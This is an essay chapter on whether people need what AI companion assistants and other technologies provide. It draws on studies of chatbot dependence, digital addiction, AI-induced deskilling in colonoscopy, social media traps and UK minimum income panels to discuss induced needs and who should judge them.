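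The rats that wouldn't eat needed food they didn't want. Biologists knew this from what happens to rats without food, not from anything about the rats' wanting or liking. Pleasure is no better a guide to need than craving, because a rat may eagerly drink water sweetened with saccharin, which gives it no nourishment. The research gives us a good reason not to infer a benefit from a strong desire, but we have to find out what people need in some other way.

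### A month with a chatbot

Two experiments have followed people who used a chatbot every day for four weeks. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang and colleagues (2025) report a trial with 981 participants, run jointly by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal conversations, impersonal ones or conversations about anything they liked. They measured loneliness, how much people socialised with others, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

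The assigned conditions made little consistent difference. Voice seemed at first to leave people less lonely and less dependent than text, but these advantages shrank among heavy users. People assigned to personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but tended to be less dependent.

Time spent with the chatbot was associated with larger differences. Heavier users were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, whichever version they had. Long sessions may have displaced time with friends, or lonely people may have used the chatbot more, since participants chose how much to use it beyond the daily minimum. Fang and colleagues say that high usage alone can't explain the outcomes. The trial also can't show whether using a chatbot was better than not using one, because it had no group without a chatbot.

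The other experiment is more relevant to needs because it tracked liking and wanting separately. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk et al., 2025) studied about 3,500 people. The researchers used a steering vector, a pattern added to a model's internal calculations, to push the assistant towards or away from seeking a relationship with the user, at five settings from −1 to 1. They also varied whether the assistant remembered earlier conversations, and whether people discussed their own health, careers and relationships or debated British policy.

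Some participants talked to the assistant every day for four weeks. In a separate study, others talked to it once and returned a month later, with no contact in between. Everyone completed established questionnaires on depression and anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social connectedness before and after.

Relationship-seeking versions of the assistant appealed to people immediately, but the appeal declined over the month, while signs of attachment and intentions to seek companionship from AI in future grew. Appeal and attachment were both highest for moderately relationship-seeking versions, rather than the most intense ones. A month of daily use had no discernible benefit for psychosocial health.

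If Ana had been in this trial, by the fourth week she might have enjoyed the sessions less than at first but been more determined to keep having them, and she might have been no less lonely. A developer who counted her sessions would conclude that the assistant was meeting a growing need. But wanting more without doing better is the pattern one would expect if desire and benefit can separate in people as they do in Berridge's animals.

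There are less dramatic explanations. Enjoyment of almost anything new fades, and people who have learned to use a product may plan to keep using it because it's convenient. The lack of benefit is also hard to interpret. Four weeks may be too short to change how lonely someone is, and many participants may have had plenty of friends already, and so no unmet need for the assistant to fill. A month of daily use didn't measurably damage people's health or relationships on average, which is modestly reassuring about harm but provides little evidence about the effects of a year's use.

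### Feeling connected and having company

All this research relies heavily on self-reports, and some of the questions overlap. For example, the four-country study measured frustrated competence partly with the statement "I feel like a failure because of the mistakes I make." A depressed student is likely to agree because of his depression, so the link between frustrated needs and depressive symptoms could come partly from measuring the same mood twice.

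Surveys taken at a single time can't show whether unmet needs came before poor well-being or after it, and a fixed tendency to give gloomy answers could make the two appear linked. Cordeiro, Paixão and colleagues (2016), in *The Portuguese Validation of the Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction and Frustration Scale*, partly addressed both problems by following school students in their final year. Met and frustrated needs predicted the students' later well-being, even after the researchers adjusted for initial well-being and for effects running in the other direction. A fixed tendency to give gloomy answers wouldn't easily produce that result. But another event, such as a family breaking up, could first damage a student's relationships and then his mood.

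Better evidence comes from outcomes that aren't self-reported, such as death. In a study published in 2013, Andrew Steptoe and colleagues followed 6,500 people in England aged 52 and over for about seven years. They measured isolation by facts such as whether people lived with a partner and how often they had contact with friends and family, and separately asked people how lonely they felt. After adjusting for health and other characteristics, they found that the most isolated people had a death rate about 26 per cent higher than the rest. Loneliness was not significantly linked to death after the same adjustments, and adjusting for it didn't weaken the link between isolation and death.

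This comes closer than the student surveys to testing whether isolation harms only people who mind it. The test is imperfect because someone can want more company without feeling lonely, and illness that the researchers didn't measure may have led some people to become isolated. Still, if being alone were harmful only through the distress it caused, we would expect loneliness to predict death better than isolation did, and it didn't.

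The result also makes it harder to accept feelings of connection as proof that a need is met. Self-determination theory describes relatedness as an experience of genuine connection, which leaves open whether a system could meet the need by producing the experience without the relationship. If only the experience matters, an assistant that made Ana feel close to someone would meet her need completely. A defender of the theory can reply that the connection has to be genuine, but that can't be established with a questionnaire about how close she feels. Kirk and colleagues measured social connectedness as well as loneliness in their trial, largely because an assistant could make Ana feel less lonely and still leave her with nobody to call.

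How much that would matter depends on why isolation is dangerous. Some of the danger may be practical, since a person who lives alone and sees no one may have nobody to notice a fall or insist on a doctor's visit. An assistant could do some of this, such as calling an ambulance, whether or not anyone thinks of it as a friend. But if the danger comes from lacking something in human contact that an assistant can't supply, Ana could feel well looked after while the risk to her health remained.

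## How a system can turn something wanted into something needed

Even if Ana's assistant can't give her what human contact would, losing it might still hurt her. When she first moved to the city, she would have missed only a pleasant conversation on a night without it. After a year, she may be unable to get to sleep without it and have nobody else to talk to. Using it would then have turned something she only wanted into something she needs. This is an induced need, which a person has only because they used a system earlier or because others have come to rely on it.

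### Desires that people can't drop

Harry Frankfurt sorted needs by how they depend on desire. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his view, a person has a free volitional need when he requires something only to satisfy a desire he could choose not to have. Ana's need for a phone charger on her first evening with the assistant was of this kind, because she could have gone to bed instead. A constrained volitional need depends on a desire the person cannot get rid of, such as an addiction. A non-volitional need, such as a sick person's need for medicine, doesn't depend on a desire. Frankfurt thought that going without harms people only if their need is constrained or non-volitional, and that only these needs have the moral force people usually associate with the word "need".

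A company could therefore make its users' needs more serious without offering them anything new. If the assistant made Ana unable to stop wanting a nightly session, her need for the charger would change from free to constrained, even though the charger and the sessions stayed the same.

But a desire can be inescapable without creating a need. A man who has supported a losing football club since childhood may be unable to stop wanting it to win, yet a defeat leaves him grumpy but otherwise fine. He doesn't need a victory in any sense that should concern other people. Desires also vary in how long they last. A smoker who can't stop wanting a cigarette this afternoon may hardly think about cigarettes in two years.

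People can also acquire needs without any such desire. A driver who has followed satellite navigation for ten years may be unable to find the hospital without it, although she has never craved it. A tenant may need a smartphone because his landlord now accepts repair requests only through an app. Under Frankfurt's classification, these needs are non-volitional, like the need for medicine, even though a product or other people's use of it created them. A system can create a need through habit, lost skill or other people's adoption, and the evidence for each is quite different.

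### Habit

Economists often define addiction as a combination of habit formation and self-control problems. Something is habit-forming if using it today makes a person want it more tomorrow. People have a self-control problem if they use more of it today than they would have chosen in advance. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) tried to measure both in the experiment mentioned earlier, in which most participants set limits on their own screen time.

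The researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 and recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. To test for habit formation, they offered a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. The group reduced its use by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, it still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less.

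If the apps weren't habit-forming, we would expect people to return to their old level of use as soon as the payments stopped. But the habit doesn't look very durable. The remaining effect shrank by more than a third between the two periods, and at that rate less than two minutes of it would be left after another twelve weeks. The researchers model habits as fading steadily in this way, which implies that the effect of a temporary push towards heavier use would fade too.

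Few participants seem to have had a desire they couldn't resist. They gave up almost an hour a day for a little over two dollars. Cutting down didn't harm them on average. Their score on an index of well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, which would put the average paid participant above about 54 per cent of the control group. They found it easier to concentrate, though their happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression didn't change significantly. The effects were more positive for people who scored higher on measures of addiction at the start. Most of these people seem to have had a strong habit they were better off weakening, rather than a need for more time on the apps.

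Individuals differ widely from the averages. In a later policy brief, *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) attribute an average of 48 minutes of use a day, or 31 per cent of the total, to self-control problems. The figure is below 10 minutes for 22 per cent of participants and above 100 minutes for 13 per cent. These estimates come from a model fitted to the experiment, so they depend on the model's assumptions. A person who uses apps for 100 minutes a day more than he would choose to is closer to Frankfurt's addict, but he has an induced need only if stopping would harm him.

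The paid participants still used the apps for nearly 90 minutes a day, so their experience doesn't show what happens when people lose the apps altogether. In other experiments that the brief reviews, people who deactivated Facebook or Instagram for several weeks also reported slightly higher well-being, but they could still use other apps. Allcott and colleagues add that short videos have become much more popular since 2020 and that their participants were adults, with an average age of 34.

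An assistant may also be harder to give up than a feed. In the month-long trial of relationship-seeking assistants, users became more attached even as the assistants' appeal faded. That is consistent with a habit turning into dependence, but the trial didn't test what happened when people lost access to the assistant.

### Lost skill

During a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious areas on the screen as the camera passes them. Four clinics in Poland introduced such software at the end of 2021 and then switched it on or off depending on the date. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) used this arrangement to find out how well doctors performed without the software after they had become used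 to it.

The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with 648 from the three months after, counting only those done without it. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of the earlier examinations and 22.4 per cent of the later ones. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop, though its true size could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

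If the software caused the drop, it created a need that doesn't depend on anyone's desires. A patient who comes in when the software is broken may be worse off than if the clinic had never bought it. She may not know the software exists, and her doctor may dislike using it, but she still has a better chance of avoiding cancer if it is working.

There are several reasons to be cautious about this result. The study had no comparison group of doctors who went without the software throughout, so something else that changed at the clinics that winter could have lowered the detection rate. The later patients were slightly younger, and a larger share were men. The drop persisted when the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but other differences between the patients may have mattered. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed. Three months is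 also a short time to lose a skill built up over decades. The doctors may have kept the skill but paid less attention because they had got used to the software pointing things out.

Another group, led by T. Okumura, followed doctors for three years and reached a more reassuring conclusion. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an October 2025 editorial about this research, reports that detection without the software did not deteriorate in more than 4,700 matched cases. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas got better, including when they worked without the software, while the others neither improved nor declined. However, the research took place at a single centre, and some of the researchers had developed the software.

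Both results could be right, since doctors might learn from the software in one clinic and rely on it instead of looking for themselves in another. The evidence shows that it is possible for AI to make experienced doctors worse, but doesn't establish that it generally does. A clinic would miss this effect if it measured performance only with the software on.

The clinics could still have been right to buy the software even if doctors really did lose skill. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which the software raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. A clinic could reasonably accept worse results on the few days when the software fails in return for better results on all the others. The bargain becomes worse if the supplier can double the price once the doctors can no longer manage without the software.

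Ana could lose a skill too. Keeping up friendships takes practice at things the assistant never requires of her, such as listening to someone else's bad day or apologising for being late. A study of colonoscopies can't show whether a year of easy conversation would make her worse at them.

### Other people's use

A product can also become harder to do without because other people use it. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which more than 1,000 American college students answered questions about TikTok and Instagram. To encourage honest answers, the researchers told students they might later receive a real offer, at a randomly drawn price, to deactivate an account.

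Students first said how much someone would have to pay them to deactivate their accounts for four weeks while everyone else stayed on. Users wanted an average of $55 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. By the usual economic measure, the apps were therefore worth a good deal to them. But the researchers also asked about a scheme in which all the participating students at their university would deactivate together. Users would have *paid* an average of $24 for this with TikTok and $6 with Instagram.

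The average TikTok user would have paid for everyone, themselves included, to quit the app, but wanted to be paid to quit on their own. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which many people feel pressure to use a product they would prefer did not exist. Among users who wished Instagram didn't exist, 76 per cent gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying, compared with 40 per cent for TikTok. The researchers found no such trap for a maps app, which people use without caring much whether their friends do.

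The averages again cover a wide range of opinion. Only 46 per cent of Instagram users put a negative value on the app's presence among their fellow students. Although 60 per cent of TikTok users put a negative value on its presence, only 33 per cent said they would prefer to live in a world without it. Some may have wanted a month's break from the app along with their friends, perhaps before exams, without wanting it to disappear. The participants were also all students, who may care more than older people about what their friends do online.

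The prices also don't show that students need Instagram. A student might demand $47 because she would feel left out for a month, which isn't usually a serious harm. David Miller distinguishes basic needs from societal needs, and Instagram would be a societal need only if she couldn't live a minimally decent life in her society without it. That could happen if landlords advertised rooms only on Instagram and study groups formed nowhere else. If she would miss only party photographs, she has a strong desire that other people's behaviour has made stronger.

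Literacy, Miller's example of a societal need, shows that when other people adopt something, they can also create a need that hardly anyone regrets. A farmer who can't read can manage in a village where nobody else can. Once contracts and medicine labels are in writing, he risks signing away his land or poisoning his child. He needs to read because other people do, yet few people would pay to abolish writing. That may be the difference between literacy and a product market trap. If so, to tell the two apart we have to ask what kind of world people prefer to live in, even though the need itself doesn't depend on their preferences.

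A company can partly control how much people lose by not using its product. As Bursztyn and colleagues point out, it can increase demand by making the product better or by making life without it worse. TikTok hides comments from people without an account, and X hides full threads. These restrictions may have other purposes, but they give people a reason to join even if they don't enjoy the platform.

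The routes can also reinforce one another. Allcott and colleagues suggest that if one person's overuse makes an app more attractive to her friends, or makes staying off it less attractive, they will use it more and form habits too. Their estimate that self-control problems explain 31 per cent of individuals' use leaves out this effect, so the share for a whole society may be higher.

### Ana at the start and after a year

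Suppose the developer of Ana's assistant switches it off without warning. If this happened in her first week, she would be annoyed, but she could phone her sister or accept a dinner invitation. Now suppose it happens after twelve months, when the invitations have stopped, she relies on the assistant to calm down after work, and her sister can't stay on the phone with her every night. Within a week of the shutdown, she is hardly sleeping and is making mistakes at her job.

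Ana needs the assistant, under Wiggins's definition, if she has it in every realistic and acceptable future in which she is unharmed at some later time. Whether she needs it therefore depends on when the developer switches it off and which later time one considers.

| | Is she harmed a week later? | Is she harmed a year later? |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off at month 0 | No. She has other people to turn to. | Not necessarily. She may have made friends by then. |
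| Switched off at month 12 | Yes. Nothing else can replace it that quickly. | Not necessarily. She may have found company again. |

At month 0, Ana doesn't need the assistant. At month 12, going without it for a week would leave her harmed at the end of that week, but she could still be unharmed a year later. The definition only requires that going without it would leave her harmed at some later time, so she has acquired a need. In Wiggins's terms, the need is entrenched over a week and replaceable over a year.

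Colton's test gives a less definite answer because it also requires that having the thing make a person's life better overall, and on the day of the shutdown nobody knows whether keeping the assistant would do that for Ana. If losing it would drive her to join a choir and make friends, she could have a terrible week but be better off for several years. In that case she doesn't need the assistant, just as the man with toothache doesn't need to skip the dentist. If losing it would only leave her alone in her flat, she does need it.

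Colton's version is right that a painful week can be worth it. But relying on this is rash when the harm is serious, since someone in a bad enough state may never get to enjoy the better years. At month 12, Ana may most need a way to give up the assistant gradually, rather than keeping it or losing it overnight. If she could cut down over three months while getting back in touch with people, she might avoid both the terrible week and another year of isolation.

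### A dilemma for a needs baseline

Anyone using a needs baseline has to decide whether Ana's new need counts. If induced needs count, a provider can give people a claim to its product by making them need it. The developer could spend a year making the assistant hard to give up, then tell a regulator that closing it would push thousands of lonely people below the minimum. If the state paid for access, the developer could profit both from creating the need and from meeting it.

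The harm to Ana in the week when she can't sleep is just as bad as it would be if nobody had caused it. The same is true for a patient whose doctor has lost the ability to spot adenomas. But if induced needs don't count, Ana has no claim to help and the patient has no claim to the software.

One might try to avoid the dilemma by asking who is responsible for the need. Luck egalitarians hold that nobody should be worse off than others unless they are responsible for it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia explains, they would compensate people for needs caused by bad luck but not for needs caused by their own choices. Ana chose to download the app and to open it each evening, so a strict luck egalitarian might say that she is owed no compensation for the resulting need.

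If people know that an app is habit-forming but act as though it weren't, their choice to use it is weak evidence that they accepted the dependence that follows. Allcott and colleagues told some participants three weeks in advance that they would be paid to cut their use. People who take habits into account should start cutting down early, because that would make the money easier to earn later. Participants correctly predicted that the payments would have lasting effects, yet their early reduction was only about 12 per cent of what the model predicts for people who fully take habits into account. The control group also underestimated its future use in every survey, by about 6 minutes a day on average.

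Even if Ana had known exactly what she was doing, refusing to help her would be harsh. Elizabeth Anderson makes this objection to luck egalitarianism, which she says abandons people harmed by their own negligence. Hospitals treat reckless drivers, and it would be strange for a needs baseline to be less generous to someone who talked to an app because she was lonely. Any solution to the dilemma therefore must not make Ana's protection depend on her being blameless.

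### Charging whoever created the need

A baseline could count every need and charge the cost of induced needs to whoever caused them. Ana would get help, and the developer would lose money by making her dependent. Courts already do something similar when they hold companies liable for harmful products. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury in *K.G.M. v. Meta et al.* held Meta and Google responsible for negligent platform design and set damages at $6 million. Allcott and colleagues note that this was the first social media addiction case to reach trial, with thousands of others pending.

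But someone first has to decide which ways of inducing a need deserve a penalty. A charge on every induced need would fall on schools for spreading literacy and on the makers of useful medical software. Allcott and colleagues describe a similar difficulty for courts, which have to distinguish addictive features from merely engaging ones. They suggest that people choosing in advance would want to avoid an addictive feature but would happily allow themselves more of an engaging one. This test is useful, but it requires good evidence of what people would choose in advance, and an assistant may have influenced that too.

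It may also be hard to say who created the need. An unwilling student stays on Instagram largely because her friends are there, and they have done nothing wrong. Bursztyn and colleagues consider a tax on social media use, which wouldn't require anyone to decide who is to blame. But if the tax persuades some students to leave, the app becomes less useful to those who stay and like it, though those who never joined feel less pressure. Companies might also hide the tax from users or pay them to offset it.

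Charging the provider has another problem that is specific to needs. If the developer must bear the cost of Ana's need for the assistant, the cheapest way to meet that need is probably to keep giving her the assistant for free. This would avoid any immediate harm to her but make her more dependent over time. The developer may also have switched the assistant off because it went bankrupt, in which case it could not pay.

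### Counting company but not the assistant

A baseline could instead count Ana's underlying need for companionship and ignore her need for this particular app. Wiggins answered the motorway planners in much the same way. The developer would then gain no special claim by making her dependent on its product, because a choir, a neighbour or a rival's assistant might meet her need just as well. This is probably the best account of what Ana has a lasting claim to, since she needed company before she downloaded the app and will still need it after she deletes it.

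This baseline doesn't account for time. A claim to company in general is little use to Ana in the week after the shutdown, because she can't make a close friend that quickly. The assistant is the only satisfier available that week, so a baseline that excludes it leaves her unprotected exactly when she is being harmed. Similarly, a patient's underlying need is for someone to find her adenoma, but if her doctor needs months to recover his skill, she needs the software in the meantime.

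Some induced needs don't come from replacing an older satisfier. Before his first injection, Parfit's addict had no need that the drug now meets in a new way. Describing the drug as a new satisfier of the general need to avoid severe pain, which he has always had, would treat an injury that someone has done to him as only a change in how he meets an old need.

If we count only the underlying need, we can also judge a provider too leniently. Suppose the assistant does give Ana some real companionship, but the cafés and choirs in her city have closed because everyone stays in with an assistant. Her need for company is still at least partly met, so the baseline shows little or no problem. But she now depends on one company's prices and decisions, and she will fall below the minimum as soon as it withdraws the product.

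### Requiring a way out that does no harm

A third answer is to let people become dependent on a product only if they can stop using it without harm. The developer might have to give Ana several months' notice before closing the assistant, help her cut down gradually, and let her take her conversation history to a competitor. This has an advantage over compensation because it applies before anyone is harmed.

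The experiment with screen-time limits suggests that small design choices can make stopping easier. Some participants could override a limit immediately, others had to wait two, five or twenty minutes, and others couldn't override it at all. Allcott and colleagues are still analysing how these versions compare. They think a short delay could help because the temptation may pass, and people would then decide more or less as they would have in advance. Most limits built into phones have no such delay. The researchers also think fewer participants would have set limits if the surveys hadn't guided them through the process.

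Occasional practice without the system may not be enough to stop people losing skill. The Polish clinics switched the software off on some days, so their doctors went on practising without it, but their unaided detection rate still fell. If the software caused the fall, clinics might also have to test unaided performance regularly and retrain doctors whose results get worse.

Being able to quit individually helps least when people use a product because others do. A student can delete Instagram, but everyone else will still be using it, so she needs a way for people to leave together. An American campaign called Wait Until 8th asks parents to pledge not to give their children smartphones before the end of eighth grade, and each pledge takes effect only once ten families in the same school year have signed. Bursztyn and colleagues recommend similar voluntary schemes for students. Some of these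 researchers have founded a company, Nomo, that organises collective breaks from social media, so they have a financial interest in the idea.

Governments could also make it easier for someone to leave a platform without her friends by requiring services to work with one another, so that she could still reach them from a smaller platform. The ACCESS Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, would require this of online communication services, though earlier versions failed. This would help a student who wants to message her friends, but it would help less if she fears missing the feed that they all talk about at lunch.

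The phrase "no harm" is also too strict. Losing a close friend can make someone miserable for months, but that doesn't mean friends should avoid becoming close. If Ana's year had gone well and she had grown close to a colleague, his moving abroad might have hurt her as much as the shutdown did. A reasonable rule would have to allow some pain on leaving and prohibit only serious harm that the provider could have avoided. It would also have to weigh the risk against the benefit, which may be enough to justify a few bad months in the case of friendship but probably not in the case of a video feed.

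These answers can be combined, since they apply at different times. A baseline could recognise Ana's lasting need for company, require the developer to plan for her departure, and give her a temporary claim to the assistant while she finds a replacement. She would hold this claim against the developer, so the developer couldn't use it to demand public money or resist closure for ever. This would work fairly well for a product that one company controls and a person can replace in a few months. It would work less well in a city where almost everyone used an assistant, because even if the developer made it easy for Ana to leave, she might have hardly anyone to spend her evenings with.

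## Who decides what people need when opinions are shaped too

Before anyone can require the developer of Ana's assistant to plan for her departure, someone has to decide that she needs company and that the assistant doesn't fully provide it. Ana may disagree, and so may her neighbours if they spend their evenings the same way. A defender of needs can say that their opinions don't matter because needs are facts. But people can't always discover the facts, and perhaps the only way to discover what Ana needs is to ask her.

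### How people learn what others need

McLeod thinks needs are facts and that people can often learn what others need without asking them. In an example he borrows, a gardener sees roses wither when they get no water and concludes that roses don't flourish without it. She then infers that they can't, because this best explains what she has seen.

People can also describe how they feel, and McLeod uses a medical distinction to explain how this helps. Patients report symptoms, such as headaches, while doctors observe signs, such as a stiff neck. Ana's statement that she isn't lonely is a report. Others could observe how well she sleeps and how many people she met last month. A system that influences Ana's opinions can change what she reports without changing anything others could observe.

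Reports are still useful if people know when to distrust them. The walker in McLeod's example can ignore his thirst because he knows his medicine causes it. Ana could discount her contentment in the same way, but only if she knew the assistant could relieve loneliness without giving her company. She might ask someone who knows more about it than she does, but if she asks the assistant, she is relying on the product whose effects are in question.

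A sign that something is wrong may not show what the person needs. McLeod gives the example of knee pain, which may not show whether someone needs exercises or surgery. Similarly, Ana may sleep badly because she is isolated or because her street is noisy. McLeod also accepts that knowing what people need to avoid harm, unlike knowing what they need to survive, seems to involve knowledge of value. A gardener can learn what roses look like without water, but that doesn't settle how good a rose has to look. Somebody has to make that kind of judgement about people's lives, and software may have influenced whoever makes it.

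### Lists drawn up by experts

A government could leave it to specialists to list people's needs and choose how to measure each one. Doyal and Gough proposed such measures for what they call intermediate needs. Some measures hardly depend on opinion. For example, a laboratory can test whether a village's water is clean, whatever the villagers think.

Companionship is harder to measure. Suppose an agency has asked people for years whether they have someone to talk to about their problems. People used to say yes because they had a friend or a sister, but Ana now says it because she has the assistant. The agency's figures could improve while people saw less of each other, even though everyone answered truthfully. The agency could instead ask how many people she met last week, but it would already have decided that only human company counts.

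Experts also use feeds and assistants, so their opinions may have shifted along with everyone else's. Their claims about the effects of isolation are fairly safe, because rival researchers can check the data. Their decision to list companionship as a need, and their view of how much of it is enough, are harder to check.

### Experience as well as expertise

Doyal and Gough argued for combining specialist knowledge with what people learn from their own lives, rather than letting experts decide alone. An epidemiologist may know that isolated people tend to die earlier, but only Ana can explain that her colleagues meet in a bar so loud that she can't follow the conversation. This suggests that researchers could identify the needs while the people concerned help choose the satisfiers. That would also give people some of the say in interpreting needs that Fraser wanted them to have.

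Ana's experience is a good guide to most satisfiers. She will know, for example, if the choir rehearses on nights when she works. But her year of evenings with an assistant is most likely to have affected her judgement of whether an assistant can satisfy a need for company, which is also a question about satisfiers. Researchers could check her answer by studying whether people who rely on assistants for company stay as healthy as people with friends. Users could then fairly complain that experts consult them on details such as rehearsal times but overrule them on more important questions.

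### Panels of the public

Members of the public in Britain have been deciding what people need since 2008 through the Minimum Income Standard, the income a household requires for a minimum socially acceptable standard of living. Groups of ordinary people agree on lists of goods and services, and researchers at Loughborough University calculate the income from those lists. The university's *Developing a new benchmark* notes that the standard is the basis for the real Living Wage and part of the Scottish Government's measure of fuel poverty, so the groups' decisions can affect what people earn.

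The Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *A Minimum Income Standard for the United Kingdom in 2026* (2026) explains how the panels work. The members of each group come from one type of household, such as pensioners or lone parents, but have a mix of social and ethnic backgrounds. The researchers ask them to think about an imaginary person rather than themselves. They picture walking around this person's home and list what she would need there, then consider what she would need outside it. A nutritionist checks the food, and other experts calculate the fuel needed. Later groups check the lists and help settle any disagreements.

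New groups draw up the lists from scratch every four years, and other groups review them two years later. In the 2026 review, 13 groups of seven to nine people could change an item only if they had a clear reason and reached a consensus. Otherwise the item stayed, and the researchers updated its price.

These rules partly protect against shaped opinion. Ana may love her assistant and still doubt that an imaginary neighbour needs one. The consensus rule also makes it hard for a passing fashion to get onto the list. But the same rule makes it hard to remove an item that marketing helped to put there, and imagining someone else's life doesn't correct for assumptions that nearly everyone shares.

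The panels also use "need" more broadly than a baseline based only on harm. They decide what a person must have to take part in society, and their agreement partly determines the answer. If a company changes what people consider an acceptable life, it may therefore change the standard itself rather than lead the panels to misjudge it.

### Broadband, Netflix and chatbots

The panels have considered home internet essential for every type of household since 2014. The 2026 groups kept it, along with an inexpensive smartphone for each adult and secondary-school child. They agreed that working-age adults need a basic laptop and that a tablet suits pensioners better. These items plausibly meet needs for work, schooling and contact with other people in a country where only 5 per cent of people over 15 had no internet at home in 2025.

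Streaming was more contentious. The 2026 groups restored a subscription to the budget for working-age adults without children, so every household's budget now includes £5.99 a month for Netflix with adverts or a similar service. Some participants said they could manage with free programmes, while others thought people needed paid ones to have a choice and keep up with popular culture. A woman in Norwich had felt left out of conversations about *Stranger Things* because she subscribed to Disney rather than Netflix.

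Her problem was real, but it came from what other people were watching, which recommenders have some influence over. If everyone had been talking about a programme on free television, she wouldn't have needed a subscription to join in. The panel may have been right about what she needs now, but it wasn't set up to consider whether she should need it.

The change in housing is a better guide to what could happen with assistants. For the first time, the 2026 budgets assume that everyone rents privately. The groups still thought social housing was good enough, but no longer believed people could get it within a reasonable time. As a result, to reach the minimum, a lone parent with two children needs to earn about £7,800 a year more than she would in social housing.

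If the cafés in Ana's city closed, a panel might similarly decide that human company was no longer a realistic minimum and budget for an assistant instead. Unlike private rent, the assistant might cost less than what it replaced, so the minimum income would fall and the figures wouldn't show the loss of human company. Participants already make such comparisons. One pointed out that £6 buys a single pint in a pub or a month of programmes to watch with friends and family. But the same groups also budgeted for three paid leisure activities a week and a monthly meal out, so they evidently didn't think cheap entertainment at home was enough.

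Researchers have used the same method to set a Minimum Digital Living Standard. The version in the Good Things Foundation's *A Minimum Digital Living Standard for UK Households in 2025* (2025) includes broadband or unlimited mobile data, a smartphone for each adult and one large-screen device per household. It also includes skills, such as avoiding scams, judging whether information is credible and managing time spent online.

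Neither the income standard nor the core contents of the digital standard includes an AI tool. When the digital groups discussed AI, they mostly treated it as something people had to learn to handle safely. Slides from the Good Things Foundation, *Minimum Digital Living Standard 2025* (2025), quote a young person who found chatbots helpful for revision but warned that people could get into the habit of using them all the time. A parent in Newcastle complained about the amount of incorrect information. Another parent, in Bristol, said influencers come across as friends, so people don't notice that a recommendation is an advertisement.

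These few remarks, chosen by the researchers, still show that people can criticise a technology they use every day. But people may notice an influence on their children more easily than one on themselves, and a panel of parents has more reason to look for it than a panel of adults discussing their own evenings.

### The charge of paternalism

An official who decides what Ana needs claims to know something about her life that she doesn't. Critics who call this paternalism think people should decide for themselves what they need and how much it matters compared with everything else they care about, as Griffin thought his scholars should. Outsiders often get this wrong. For example, institutions that confined disabled people for most of their lives often claimed to be meeting their needs.

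The idea that opinions are shaped makes the danger worse. An official who believes that software has influenced Ana has a reason to discount anything she says in her defence, and the more firmly she says it, the more influenced she will seem. Officials could dismiss religious converts or striking workers in the same way. Officials also have their own interests. A council that wanted to save money might conclude that AI assistants meet lonely pensioners' need for company, and attribute the pensioners' complaints to nostalgia.

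McLeod suggests that fear of paternalism may explain why some people say needs are felt. If a patient could feel her needs, she would be the best judge of them, and nobody else could presume to tell her what they were. As he says, that fear is a motive for believing that needs are felt, but it isn't evidence that they are.

But knowing what someone needs doesn't give anyone the right to impose it. A surgeon may know that a patient needs an operation and still have to accept her refusal. A baseline can require others to offer Ana company, or not to cut her off from it, while leaving her free to stay at home. This answers the fear that officials will run people's lives, but not the complaint that they will offer the wrong things, since an agency that funds assistants may have no money left for choirs.

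Defenders of needs reply that the people affected can help decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the charge of paternalism assumes these people have no part in the decision, whereas Braybrooke gives them one, as do Doyal and Gough. The British panels go further, because the public draws up most of the list. If Ana sat on a panel, she could argue against anyone who thought she needed more company than she wanted, and they would have to persuade her or find a compromise.

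### When participants use the product

This is a good reply to the complaint that outsiders are imposing their own values. But people who are entitled to decide can still be wrong, and the reply is weaker if the systems under review have shaped those people's opinions. Suppose a panel is deciding whether people need companion assistants, and most of its members have used one every evening for a year. The developer may have influenced all of those members, even though no official has told them what to think.

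Adding more panels helps only with mistakes that vary from person to person. Suppose each member has an independent 30 per cent chance of wrongly thinking that people need an assistant. The chance that at least five members of an eight-person panel start with this view is about 6 per cent, and the chance that this happens in two separate panels is about 0.3 per cent. If one popular assistant has persuaded most of the population, nearly every panel will start with the same mistake, and later panels will confirm what earlier ones decided.

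The choice of members therefore matters more than the number of groups. The income panels draw each group from the households it discusses, which makes sense for pensioners but would fill a panel on companion assistants with users. A better panel would also include people who have never used one, people who have stopped using one, and relatives of heavy users. It could hear from researchers before it began. Leaving users out would be a mistake, because they know things about the product that nobody else does, and outsiders would be deciding for them.

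A mixture of users and non-users becomes harder to find as a product spreads. When almost everyone has a smartphone, the few people without one may be unusual in other ways, and nobody can be sure what they would have thought if smartphones hadn't existed. A panel could record its views before a product becomes common, and researchers could compare them with a similar panel's views some years later. The comparison would show that opinion had changed but not which panel was right. People may have learned something useful in the meantime, as many pensioners did about the internet.

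An assistant might also run the discussion. This would be much cheaper than paying researchers to travel around the country, and could let thousands of people take part. But whoever runs a discussion can influence it. A group in Bristol discussing the cost of a takeaway for one person mentioned both £15 and £20. The researcher asked whether £20 was enough, and a man agreed that £20 was probably more realistic. The question was reasonable, since the figure had come from the group, but asking about £15 might have led to a different answer.

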